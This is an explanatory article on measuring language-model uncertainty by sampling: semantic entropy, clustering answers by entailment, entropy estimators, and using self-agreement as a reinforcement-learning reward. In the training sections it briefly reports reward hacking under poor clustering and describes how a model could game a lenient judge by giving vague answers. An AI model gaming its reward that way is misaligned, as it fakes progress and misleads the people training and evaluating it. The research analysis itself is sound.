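# Semantic entropy and answer agreement as measures of language-model uncertainty and as training rewards

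## What it means to measure a language model's uncertainty by sampling it

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same question. Sampling-based uncertainty estimation uses this variation. A researcher asks the model one question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the spread over the groups as an estimate of the model's uncertainty. With ten answers, the estimate is zero if they all name the same city and high if they name six different cities. The method needs no correct answer for comparison, so it works on questions that nobody has checked. Since 2025, researchers have also used agreement among a model's answers as a training reward, which raises the question of whether agreement remains useful as evidence.

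### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long. Given the question and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it, and repeats the calculation. The probability of a complete response s to a question x is therefore a product:

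P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Each factor is at most one, so long responses have very small probabilities even where their content is beyond doubt.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it returns the same response every time. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, so responses differ between runs. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 keep those values at a temperature of 1, but become 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A sample is one complete response drawn at a temperature above zero, called a rollout in reinforcement learning.

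The uncertainty estimate depends on the sampling temperature. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, varied the temperature on a set of trivia questions and found that higher temperatures gave more diverse but less accurate answers. Their uncertainty score separated right answers from wrong ones best at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled only from fairly probable tokens at a temperature of 1 and reported that the details made little difference. They drew one further answer at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and used it to judge the model's accuracy.

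### Uncertainty over wording and over meaning

Shannon entropy, which takes its name from the mathematician Claude Shannon, expresses the spread of a probability distribution as a single number:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question. If each has probability 0.5, then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. Entropy falls to 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero when one answer has all the probability. The maximum rises with the number of outcomes, reaching 2.30 for ten equally likely answers.

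The entropy depends on what counts as an outcome. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94, the same as if the answers were "Paris", "Rome" and "London", even though most of the variation here is in the phrasing. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers leaves two outcomes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

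Sampled answers with the same meaning form a meaning cluster, and semantic entropy is the entropy over these clusters. A simpler score is the majority share, the fraction of samples in the largest cluster. Both scores require deciding whether two answers mean the same thing, usually by checking whether each implies the other.

### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

High semantic entropy is a sign of one kind of error, which Farquhar and colleagues call a confabulation. A confabulation is an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, because it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random draw. In their example, a language model asked what the cancer drug Sotorasib targets sometimes answers KRAS G12C, the correct mutant protein, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which has a different mutation, even though the instructions are identical.

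Other errors recur when the model is resampled. A model whose training text repeats a common misconception may give that misconception every time. Farquhar and colleagues also mention systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and they do not expect semantic entropy to catch any of these. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) formally define repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They compare the greedy answer to a question with 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same as it does, and an inconsistent error if even one differs in meaning. The looser term "consistent error" also covers a mistake that appears in most but not all of the samples.

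Someone who reads a single answer cannot tell a confabulation from a consistent error. Resampling exposes the confabulation because the answers G12C and G12D fall into different clusters. A fully consistent error has a semantic entropy of zero, the same as a correct answer that the model always gives, so resampling cannot expose it.

### Voting over reasoning trajectories

On problems that take several steps, a sample usually contains a reasoning trajectory, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many trajectories, setting the reasoning aside, and returning the answer that occurs most often:

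â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, and the term in the sum is 1 when that answer equals a and 0 otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

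Voting works on the idea that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer however much they differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. It depends heavily on the mistakes being spread out. Suppose a model is right in 30 percent of its samples. If the other 70 percent is spread over fourteen wrong answers at 5 percent each, the right answer wins given enough samples. If 40 percent lands on a single wrong answer, that answer wins, even though the accuracy of one sample is the same. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, therefore treats the diversity of a model's errors as more important than its accuracy in determining whether voting works.

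### Calibration and AUROC

An uncertainty score is useful only if it tracks correctness, and researchers check this in two ways. The first is calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent of them are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply this idea to sampled answers. They take the answer in the largest cluster as the model's prediction and that cluster's share of the samples as its confidence, so a calibrated model should be right on 70 percent of the questions where the share is 70 percent. They found this roughly true of base models, which have had only their initial training in predicting text, as long as the models answered directly. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did step-by-step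 reasoning.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers have majority shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two incorrect answers have 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher share in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one has an AUROC of 1. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues.

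A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every confidence value doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same, but it spoils the calibration. A model that is right on 70 percent of questions and assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Both measures are also averages over a set of questions, so a score can do well on them and still fail completely on the consistent errors in the set.

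### Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In mathematics and similar subjects, the reward can come from a gold label, the known correct answer to a training question. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek required its model to write the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it. In the simplest version of this scheme, a correct sample gets a reward of 1 and any other sample gets 0.

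Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains a second model, of similar size, to predict how much reward to expect, so that training can respond to results that are better or worse than expected. GRPO does without the second model. It draws a group of samples for one question and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of sample i is

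Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / sd

where rᵢ is the sample's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Every token in the sample receives this same advantage, the reasoning as well as the answer. Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and samples with a negative one less likely. Two further devices keep the updates moderate: a cap on how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

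Suppose two samples out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct sample has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven of the eight are correct, the values are +0.38 and −2.65. When a share p of the samples is correct, a correct sample gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1−p)), so the rarer result always has the advantage of larger magnitude. When all eight samples earn the same reward, the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as in *OR Else* (2026), so every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

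Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it gives more weight to questions on which the samples vary little in correctness. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but that gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct samples, and the model may learn the most from those.

GRPO doesn't check whether the rewards are correct. If a gold label is wrong, the samples that match it get a positive advantage, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that human labelling is also expensive, and that reliable labels become harder to get as models match or pass the experts in specialised fields.

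### From measuring agreement to rewarding it

Researchers first used agreement among samples to choose answers. In 2022 Wang and colleagues noted in passing that the share of samples behind the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested using it as an uncertainty estimate. Their vote required short answers that a program could match exactly. Kuhn and colleagues removed the need for exact matches in 2023 with semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed into a detector of confabulations for newer chat models in *Nature* in 2024. From 2022 on, others had been fine-tuning models on the trajectories that a majority vote selected. In April 2025 Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, in *TTRL*, replaced the gold label in reinforcement learning with the majority answer. The same month Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, made low semantic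 entropy itself the training objective. In 2026 He and colleagues compared a family of such rewards and found that performance first rose and later fell.

Training a model to agree with itself raises the question of whether its agreement still indicates correctness. Before such training, agreement is a by-product of how the model answers, and its value as evidence depends on wrong answers differing from one another. How much they differ can vary. Althoubi ran two models on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

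Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in a majority vote: the sampled majority may differ from the model's most probable answer, or the most probable answer may itself be wrong. Drawing more samples reduces only the first. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60 percent of the time, a majority of 15 samples is right 79 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 samples about 98 percent. If the model picks the right answer only 40 percent of the time, those figures fall to 21 and 2 percent, because extra samples make the majority more likely to match the model's most probable answer even when that answer is wrong. They argue that nobody can generally detect this second error without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong majority looks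 just as reliable as a right one.

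## Deciding which sampled answers mean the same thing

Semantic entropy and the majority share are both computed from clusters of answers with the same meaning, so a clustering mistake carries over into the score. A program can group numbers or option letters with a few rules. For free text, a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

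### Clustering answers one at a time

Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as meaning the same thing if each entails the other, which is known as bidirectional entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the two differ in meaning because the second doesn't give the day or month and so doesn't entail the first.

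The judge usually needs the question as well as the answers. "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", but not on its own, because the word alone is not a claim. Kuhn and colleagues therefore attach the question to each answer before comparing the answers.

The algorithm takes the sampled answers in order:

1. The first answer opens a cluster and becomes its representative.
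2. The program compares each later answer with the representative of each existing cluster in turn.
3. If the answer and a representative entail each other, the answer joins that cluster.
4. If the answer matches no representative, it opens a new cluster.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, illustrate semantic entropy with the question "What is the capital of Canada?" Suppose a model gives five answers: "Ottawa", "The answer is Toronto", "It's Ottawa", "Toronto" and "Ottawa is the capital". The first answer starts cluster A. The second does not match "Ottawa", so it starts cluster B. The third matches A's representative and joins A. The fourth does not match A's representative but matches B's, so it joins B. The fifth joins A. Cluster A now has three of the five answers, so the majority share is 0.6. The program made five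 comparisons, while comparing every pair would have taken ten.

The number of comparisons saved depends on how much the answers vary. Ten answers take nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison can require two entailment judgements. Kuhn and colleagues considered the added computation small because most questions produced few clusters and each comparison was fast. Their entailment model was so much smaller than the model under test that one comparison took less time than generating a single token.

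### Entailment models, prompted models and embeddings

The judge in that work was DeBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned to label a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 generations they labelled by hand and found an accuracy of 92.7 percent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5 percent on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94 percent for a larger version of DeBERTa, based on checks of the clusters by Claude 4.5 that the researchers then reviewed. All of these figures are for short answers. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses DeBERTa-large, and in some runs cuts each pair of answers to 100 tokens, which could hide a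 difference that comes late in a longer answer.

A general-purpose language model can be prompted to do the same job. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first entailed the second. They chose it for sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. A smaller model may be good enough. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compares judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters on a related task, matching a model's answers to reference answers, and finds that their accuracy differs by 1.4 percent on average. When the two disagreed, the smaller one had usually rejected a less obvious rewording.

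A language-model judge seems to agree with people less often when it assesses a whole set of answers at once. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two annotators scored 100 lists of five answers according to how the answers grouped by meaning. The judge gave the same score as the annotators on 66 percent of the lists, and a score within one point of theirs on 91 percent.

Comparing answers by their embeddings takes less computation. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program then puts two answers in the same cluster if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, exceeds a threshold. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, used a threshold of 0.75, chosen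 with help from native speakers, for answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. *HEDGE* (2025) explains that an entailment judge has to run on pairs of answers, whereas an embedding model runs once per answer. Ten answers therefore need up to 90 runs of the judge but only ten of the embedding model. Counting shared words, which *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) includes among its measures of equivalence, takes even less computation. But it misses paraphrases such as "Poland" and "The early Polish state", which have no words in common.

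Embeddings can be similar for answers that differ in meaning, such as KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested several judges on 131 questions with more than one right answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and a human annotator sorted the answers by meaning. The table covers the questions on which the annotator found at least two meanings. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the judge and the annotator agreed about whether the two answers mean the same thing. Normalised mutual information compares the groupings as a whole, from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones.

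| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, maximum distance 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, maximum distance 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, maximum distance 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

With a strict threshold, embeddings did about as well as the prompted model. As the threshold loosened, answers with different meanings ended up in the same group, and agreement with the human grouping dropped sharply. The DeBERTa model did well even though McCabe and colleagues left the question out of its input, so context may matter less for some sets of questions than the Paris example suggests.

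A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, cluster embeddings and reject any grouping in which the answers lie too far, on average, from the most central answer in their cluster. The best limit was between 0.10 and 0.15 for Falcon-7B-Instruct and between 0.20 and 0.25 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. With tuned limits, the method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, though often by a small margin. With Falcon on TriviaQA, for example, it scored 0.796, against 0.791 for entailment clustering. Raveendran and colleagues picked the limits that gave the highest AUROC, which requires knowing which answers are correct, and avoiding that requirement is a main attraction of sampling.

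### Final answers and the reasoning before them

Most of this machinery is unnecessary in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues have the model box its final answer, as DeepSeek did. A program extracts the boxed answers, parses them as mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so that 1/2 and 0.5 can count as the same answer. The check takes almost no time. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way took 8.7 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with 8.5 hours for ordinary GRPO with gold labels. Zhang and colleagues consider this rule-based check accurate for mathematics but give no error rate.

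For questions with free-text answers, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained to mark answers against a key. The prompt presents one sampled answer as the ground truth and the other as a student's attempt, with an instruction not to solve the problem. If the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No", the two answers go in the same cluster. The paper describes this check as bidirectional, but its simplified code checks each pair in only one direction, with the cluster's representative as the ground truth. The extra model added more training time than the rules did. A 7-billion-parameter run took 14.6 hours, compared with 12.4 for GRPO.

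Both versions ignore everything outside the final answer box. Suppose a model is asked to simplify 16/64. One sample divides the top and bottom by 16, while another crosses out the 6 in each number. Both get 1/4, so they are put in the same cluster and count as agreeing, although the second method is invalid. The self-consistency vote also counts them as agreeing.

Discarding the reasoning and comparing only final answers keeps the model from looking uncertain about an answer it reaches every time. Two sound solutions can take quite different steps, and a judge that compared them in full would put them in separate clusters. But agreement on the final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound, especially when there are few possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two random guesses match a quarter of the time.

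### Splitting long answers into claims

Bidirectional entailment works poorly on whole paragraphs. Two biographies of the same person may agree on ten facts and differ on one, and then neither entails the other. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into a question that the claim would answer.

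They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and then used a language model to split the text into 150 factual claims. Checking by hand, they found that 45 of the claims were false. For each claim, the procedure was as follows:

1. A language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer.
2. GPT-4 gave three new, brief answers to each question, with the biography up to that point as context.
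3. The program clustered the three answers together with the original claim and computed the semantic entropy.
4. The average over the six questions became the claim's uncertainty score.

This takes 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole set. The questions sometimes missed an obvious aspect of the claim, and Farquhar and colleagues name the question-writing step as the main source of error.

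They also switched to DeBERTa for deciding whether answers matched, because it gave better results than the prompted models on this task. DeBERTa tended to miss some real matches, so they loosened the rule and counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. To handle refusals, they set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

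Claims in a long text also depend on one another, so splitting the text into claims doesn't make them independent tests. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, computed semantic entropy for false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and there were almost four times as many of these later claims as first ones. Chakrabarti's explanation is that once the text contains a false claim, the continuation becomes predictable again, even though it rests on an error.

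### How clustering errors bias the score

If a judge splits answers that mean the same thing, the model looks more uncertain than it is. For example, if ten equivalent answers end up in two clusters of five, the semantic entropy is 0.69 when it should be zero. Merging answers that differ makes the model look too certain. If six answers are "Ottawa" and four are "Toronto", the entropy should be 0.67, but merging them lowers it to zero and raises the majority share from 0.6 to 1. When the purpose is to catch errors, a false merge is worse than the false alarm caused by a false split, because it can hide a confabulation.

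Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the answers they show, one gives the year 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. Strict bidirectional entailment puts the year and the full date in separate groups, so the method flagged a probable confabulation although none of the answers conflict. The judge applied its rule correctly, but whether the day matters depends on why someone is asking, and for a different question separating them would have been right.

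In the audit that found 94 percent accuracy, most of the errors were differently worded refusals that DeBERTa had put in separate clusters. This mistake may help the user, because under perfect clustering a model that always replies that it doesn't know would have an entropy of zero, the same as a model that is sure of its answer. Splitting the refusals happens to raise the entropy, and the rule for biographies is designed to have a similar effect.

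The algorithm also assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes clustering methods as making the strongest assumption about how answers relate to one another, because they require a yes-or-no relation that is both symmetric and transitive. If equivalence is transitive, the algorithm can safely compare each answer with only one representative of each cluster. Perfect bidirectional entailment would be transitive, but a judge that errs on some pairs may not be, and the looser rule for biographies is not. The entropy can then depend on the order in which the program reads the answers. For example, under the looser rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", but the two dates contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, it becomes the representative, both dates join its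 cluster, and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 March 1998" has to start a second cluster, and the entropy is 0.64.

*HEDGE* avoids this dependence on order by comparing all pairs of answers and putting any answers linked by a chain of matches in the same cluster. However, a single mistaken match can join two large clusters. *HEDGE* also uses a contradiction filter to keep opposite answers apart.

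### Clustering errors in training

A clustering mistake made while measuring uncertainty spoils the score for one question, but the same mistake made during training can change the model. Zhang and colleagues report an example in an appendix on EMPO, their method of rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. They first used DeBERTa to cluster free-text answers, which could be numbers, matrices, sentences or code. The clustering was poor, training did not scale up, and they saw frequent reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at the task. After they switched to the 1.5-billion-parameter marking model, training worked on these questions too. This is evidence that the choice of clustering model matters, but the appendix gives no figures to show how much, and it does not describe what the hacking looked like.

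In EMPO, a sample's reward is its cluster's share of the samples, so a false split lowers the reward for the answers it separates. Suppose that out of twelve samples, six give the correct answer, four give the same wrong answer, and the other two each give a different wrong answer. With perfect clustering, the correct samples earn 0.5 and the four matching wrong ones earn 0.33. But if the correct answer comes in two wordings, three samples each, and the judge separates them, the correct samples earn only 0.25. That is the group average, so their advantage is zero. The four matching wrong samples still earn 0.33 and are the only ones with a positive advantage. Training then makes their answer more likely, even though more samples gave the correct one.

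False merges create a different incentive. If the judge tends to match vague answers with almost anything, a model can raise its reward by becoming vague. Training would favour vague answers as soon as they appeared among the samples, and the judge would wrongly merge answers on more and more questions.

Zhang and colleagues argue that using a trained judge does not count as supervision, because the judge only classifies two answers as the same or different and does not rank them by quality.

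## Turning groups of answers into an uncertainty score

After clustering a model's answers by meaning, a program has to reduce the clusters to a single number. Suppose ten sampled answers fall into three clusters, with six in A, three in B and one in C. Several scores can summarise this split, but they measure different things, and each is only an estimate from ten samples.

### Weighting clusters by probability or by count

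Farquhar and colleagues define the probability of a meaning c as the total probability of all the token sequences that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every sequence s in c

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these probabilities. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The probability-weighted estimator therefore uses only the sampled answers. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, divides each total by the sum over all clusters, and takes the entropy of the results:

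SE = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, where qᵢ = (total for cluster i) / (total for all clusters)

The discrete estimator uses the same entropy formula, but qᵢ is the fraction of samples in the cluster. In the example, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). This estimator needs only the text of the answers, so Farquhar and colleagues could use it for GPT-4, which didn't disclose its token probabilities at the time. On the models where they could compute both versions, the two detected errors about equally well. McCabe and colleagues also found that the two were close on average, although the weighted version performed better when a very rare meaning was overrepresented in the sample by chance.

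Sequence probabilities depend heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of four tokens has a probability of 0.66 and an answer of twenty tokens has 0.12. The short answer gets over five times the weight, though the model was equally confident at each step. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this with length normalisation, which replaces the sum of the log-probabilities by their mean:

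(1/L) Σ ln P(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, x), where L is the number of tokens

Both answers now have a value of 0.9 when converted back from logarithms. Suppose the ten answers in the example all have different wordings, with normalised values of 0.8 for each answer in A, 0.5 for each in B and 0.2 for the one in C. The cluster totals are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.2. These add up to 6.5, so they are no longer probabilities, and each must be divided by 6.5 to give shares of 0.74, 0.23 and 0.03. The entropy is 0.67, compared with 0.90 from the counts.

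Length normalisation averages log-probability over an answer's tokens, which discards the fact that a long answer is a less probable sequence. Farquhar and colleagues interpret it as an assumption that expected uncertainty doesn't depend on length, and acknowledge that it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) compares the estimator with and without normalisation on twelve combinations of model and dataset. With two samples per question, the version without normalisation detected errors better in ten of the twelve. With five samples, the normalised version did better in eleven. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, and Ciosek and colleagues concluded that it was hard to say which version is better.

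### Entropy, majority share and pairwise agreement

The sum of the squared shares measures pairwise agreement as the probability that two answers picked at random from the sample have the same meaning, when the same answer can be picked twice. In the example it is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Excluding comparisons of an answer with itself leaves 18 matching pairs out of 45, or 0.40, which is a better estimate of how often two new answers would agree.

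Agreement can be measured between pairs of responses without clustering them. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) splits each of five responses into separate claims. The agreement between two responses is the number of claims they share divided by the number of distinct claims in the two responses. If two responses make three claims each and share two, they contain four distinct claims, so their agreement is 2/4, or 0.5.

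The table compares four ways in which ten answers could split.

| Split | Majority share | Lead over runner-up | Sum of squared shares | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The majority share depends only on the largest cluster, so it is the same in the top two rows. Entropy also depends on how the remaining answers divide, and it is higher for a split of 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 than for 6, 3, 1 because the remaining answers are more scattered. By the lead over the runner-up, 6, 3, 1 is the more uncertain split, since the top answer leads by only three rather than five. A user who wants to know how varied the model's answers are might prefer entropy, but the lead is more useful for judging which answer would win a larger vote.

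Entropy also gives small clusters a lot of weight. The single answer in cluster C contributes 0.23 of the total of 0.90. This is why ten answers split 8, 1, 1 have a higher entropy than ten split 7, 3, even though the largest cluster is bigger. The sum of squares ranks these two splits the other way, because squaring makes small shares almost vanish. All these scores treat any two clusters as equally different, so answers of 1998 and 1999 count as the same amount of disagreement as 1998 and 1850.

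*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by ln k, its maximum for k samples, so that scores from different numbers of samples all lie between 0 and 1. This gives the example a score of 0.39. The scores still aren't fully comparable, because a hundred samples split 60, 30 and 10 have the same entropy as the example, 0.90, but a normalised score of only 0.20.

### Why few samples underestimate entropy

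Entropy computed from counts is too low on average. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) sets out the classical explanation. Entropy is a concave function, meaning that the entropy of an average distribution is at least as high as the average of the entropies. The observed shares vary randomly around the true ones, so the average entropy of the observed shares falls below the true entropy. For r possible meanings and a large number of samples n, the shortfall is roughly

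(r − 1) / (2n)

With three meanings and ten samples, the shortfall is 2/20, or 0.10 nats. The shortfall grows with the number of meanings, so small samples understate the difference between moderately and highly uncertain questions. If the shortfall were the same for every question, it would not change their ranking by uncertainty.

Statisticians have known about this bias since the 1950s. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) divides the corrections into those for a known or small number of alternatives and those for an unknown, possibly unlimited number. The simplest correction adds (r − 1)/(2n), where r is the number of meanings in the sample. It works badly when data are sparse. *Orthographic depth at two scales, with English also matched for lexicon size* (2026), a study of spelling systems, tested it on 20,000 artificial units with a true entropy of one bit (0.69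 nats) and two observations each. The uncorrected estimate was 0.503 bits, and the correction raised it only to 0.684. With two equally likely outcomes, both observations match half the time, and the correction then adds nothing because r is 1.

Language-model answers have the same problem because rare meanings often don't appear at all. A meaning with a probability of 5 percent is missing from ten samples 60 percent of the time. McCabe and colleagues apply a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The Good–Turing formula estimates how much of the probability the observed meanings cover:

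coverage = 1 − (number of clusters with one answer) / n

The split 6, 3, 1 has one cluster with a single answer, so its estimated coverage is 0.9. The split 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 has four, so its estimated coverage is 0.6. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each observed share by the coverage, then divides each meaning's entropy term by the probability that a sample of this size would include it. This division gives rare meanings in the sample more weight to compensate for meanings the sample missed.

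| Estimate of entropy | 6, 3, 1 | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From counts alone | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| Adding (r − 1)/(2n) | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Chao–Shen | 1.06 | 1.84 |

McCabe and colleagues also built a hybrid that estimates the number of meanings partly from the strength of entailment between answers. They gave each method ten samples and compared its result with the probability-weighted entropy of 100 samples. Across five models and four datasets, the hybrid always had the lowest error of the three discrete estimators. For Gemma-3-12B on a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 with plain counts to 0.69. The 100-sample reference is also an estimate, and they found that probability weighting has the same downward bias as counting. False splits in the clustering raise the score, so it can end up too high or too low.

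Sample size can have a large effect on entropy when a question has many possible answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) grouped equivalent programs written by GPT-4o for 175 competition problems. The average entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples per problem to 2.23 with thirty, then grew much more slowly as more samples were added.

### Taking more samples only where they help

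Ciosek and colleagues treat the true probabilities of the meanings as unknown and calculate how plausible each possible set of values is, given the samples. They begin with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of expressing uncertainty about a set of probabilities that sum to one. If there are K possible meanings and nⱼ of the N samples have meaning j, the expected entropy is

E[h] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σ (nⱼ + α)/(N + Kα) × ψ(nⱼ + α + 1)

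Here α sets how strongly the estimate favours equal probabilities before any samples are drawn, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. For the split 6, 3, 1 with α = 1, the expected entropy is 0.91 if only three meanings are possible and 1.22 if there are five. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the number of possible meanings, which is not known in advance. Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training questions to estimate how common each number is, then average the expected entropy over the numbers consistent with the sample.

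The estimator also uses each answer's sequence probability as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If the exact string "It's Paris" has a probability of 0.7, the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.7, whatever the counts are. This makes the estimator useful even with one sample, because if that answer has a probability near one, all other meanings combined must have a probability near zero.

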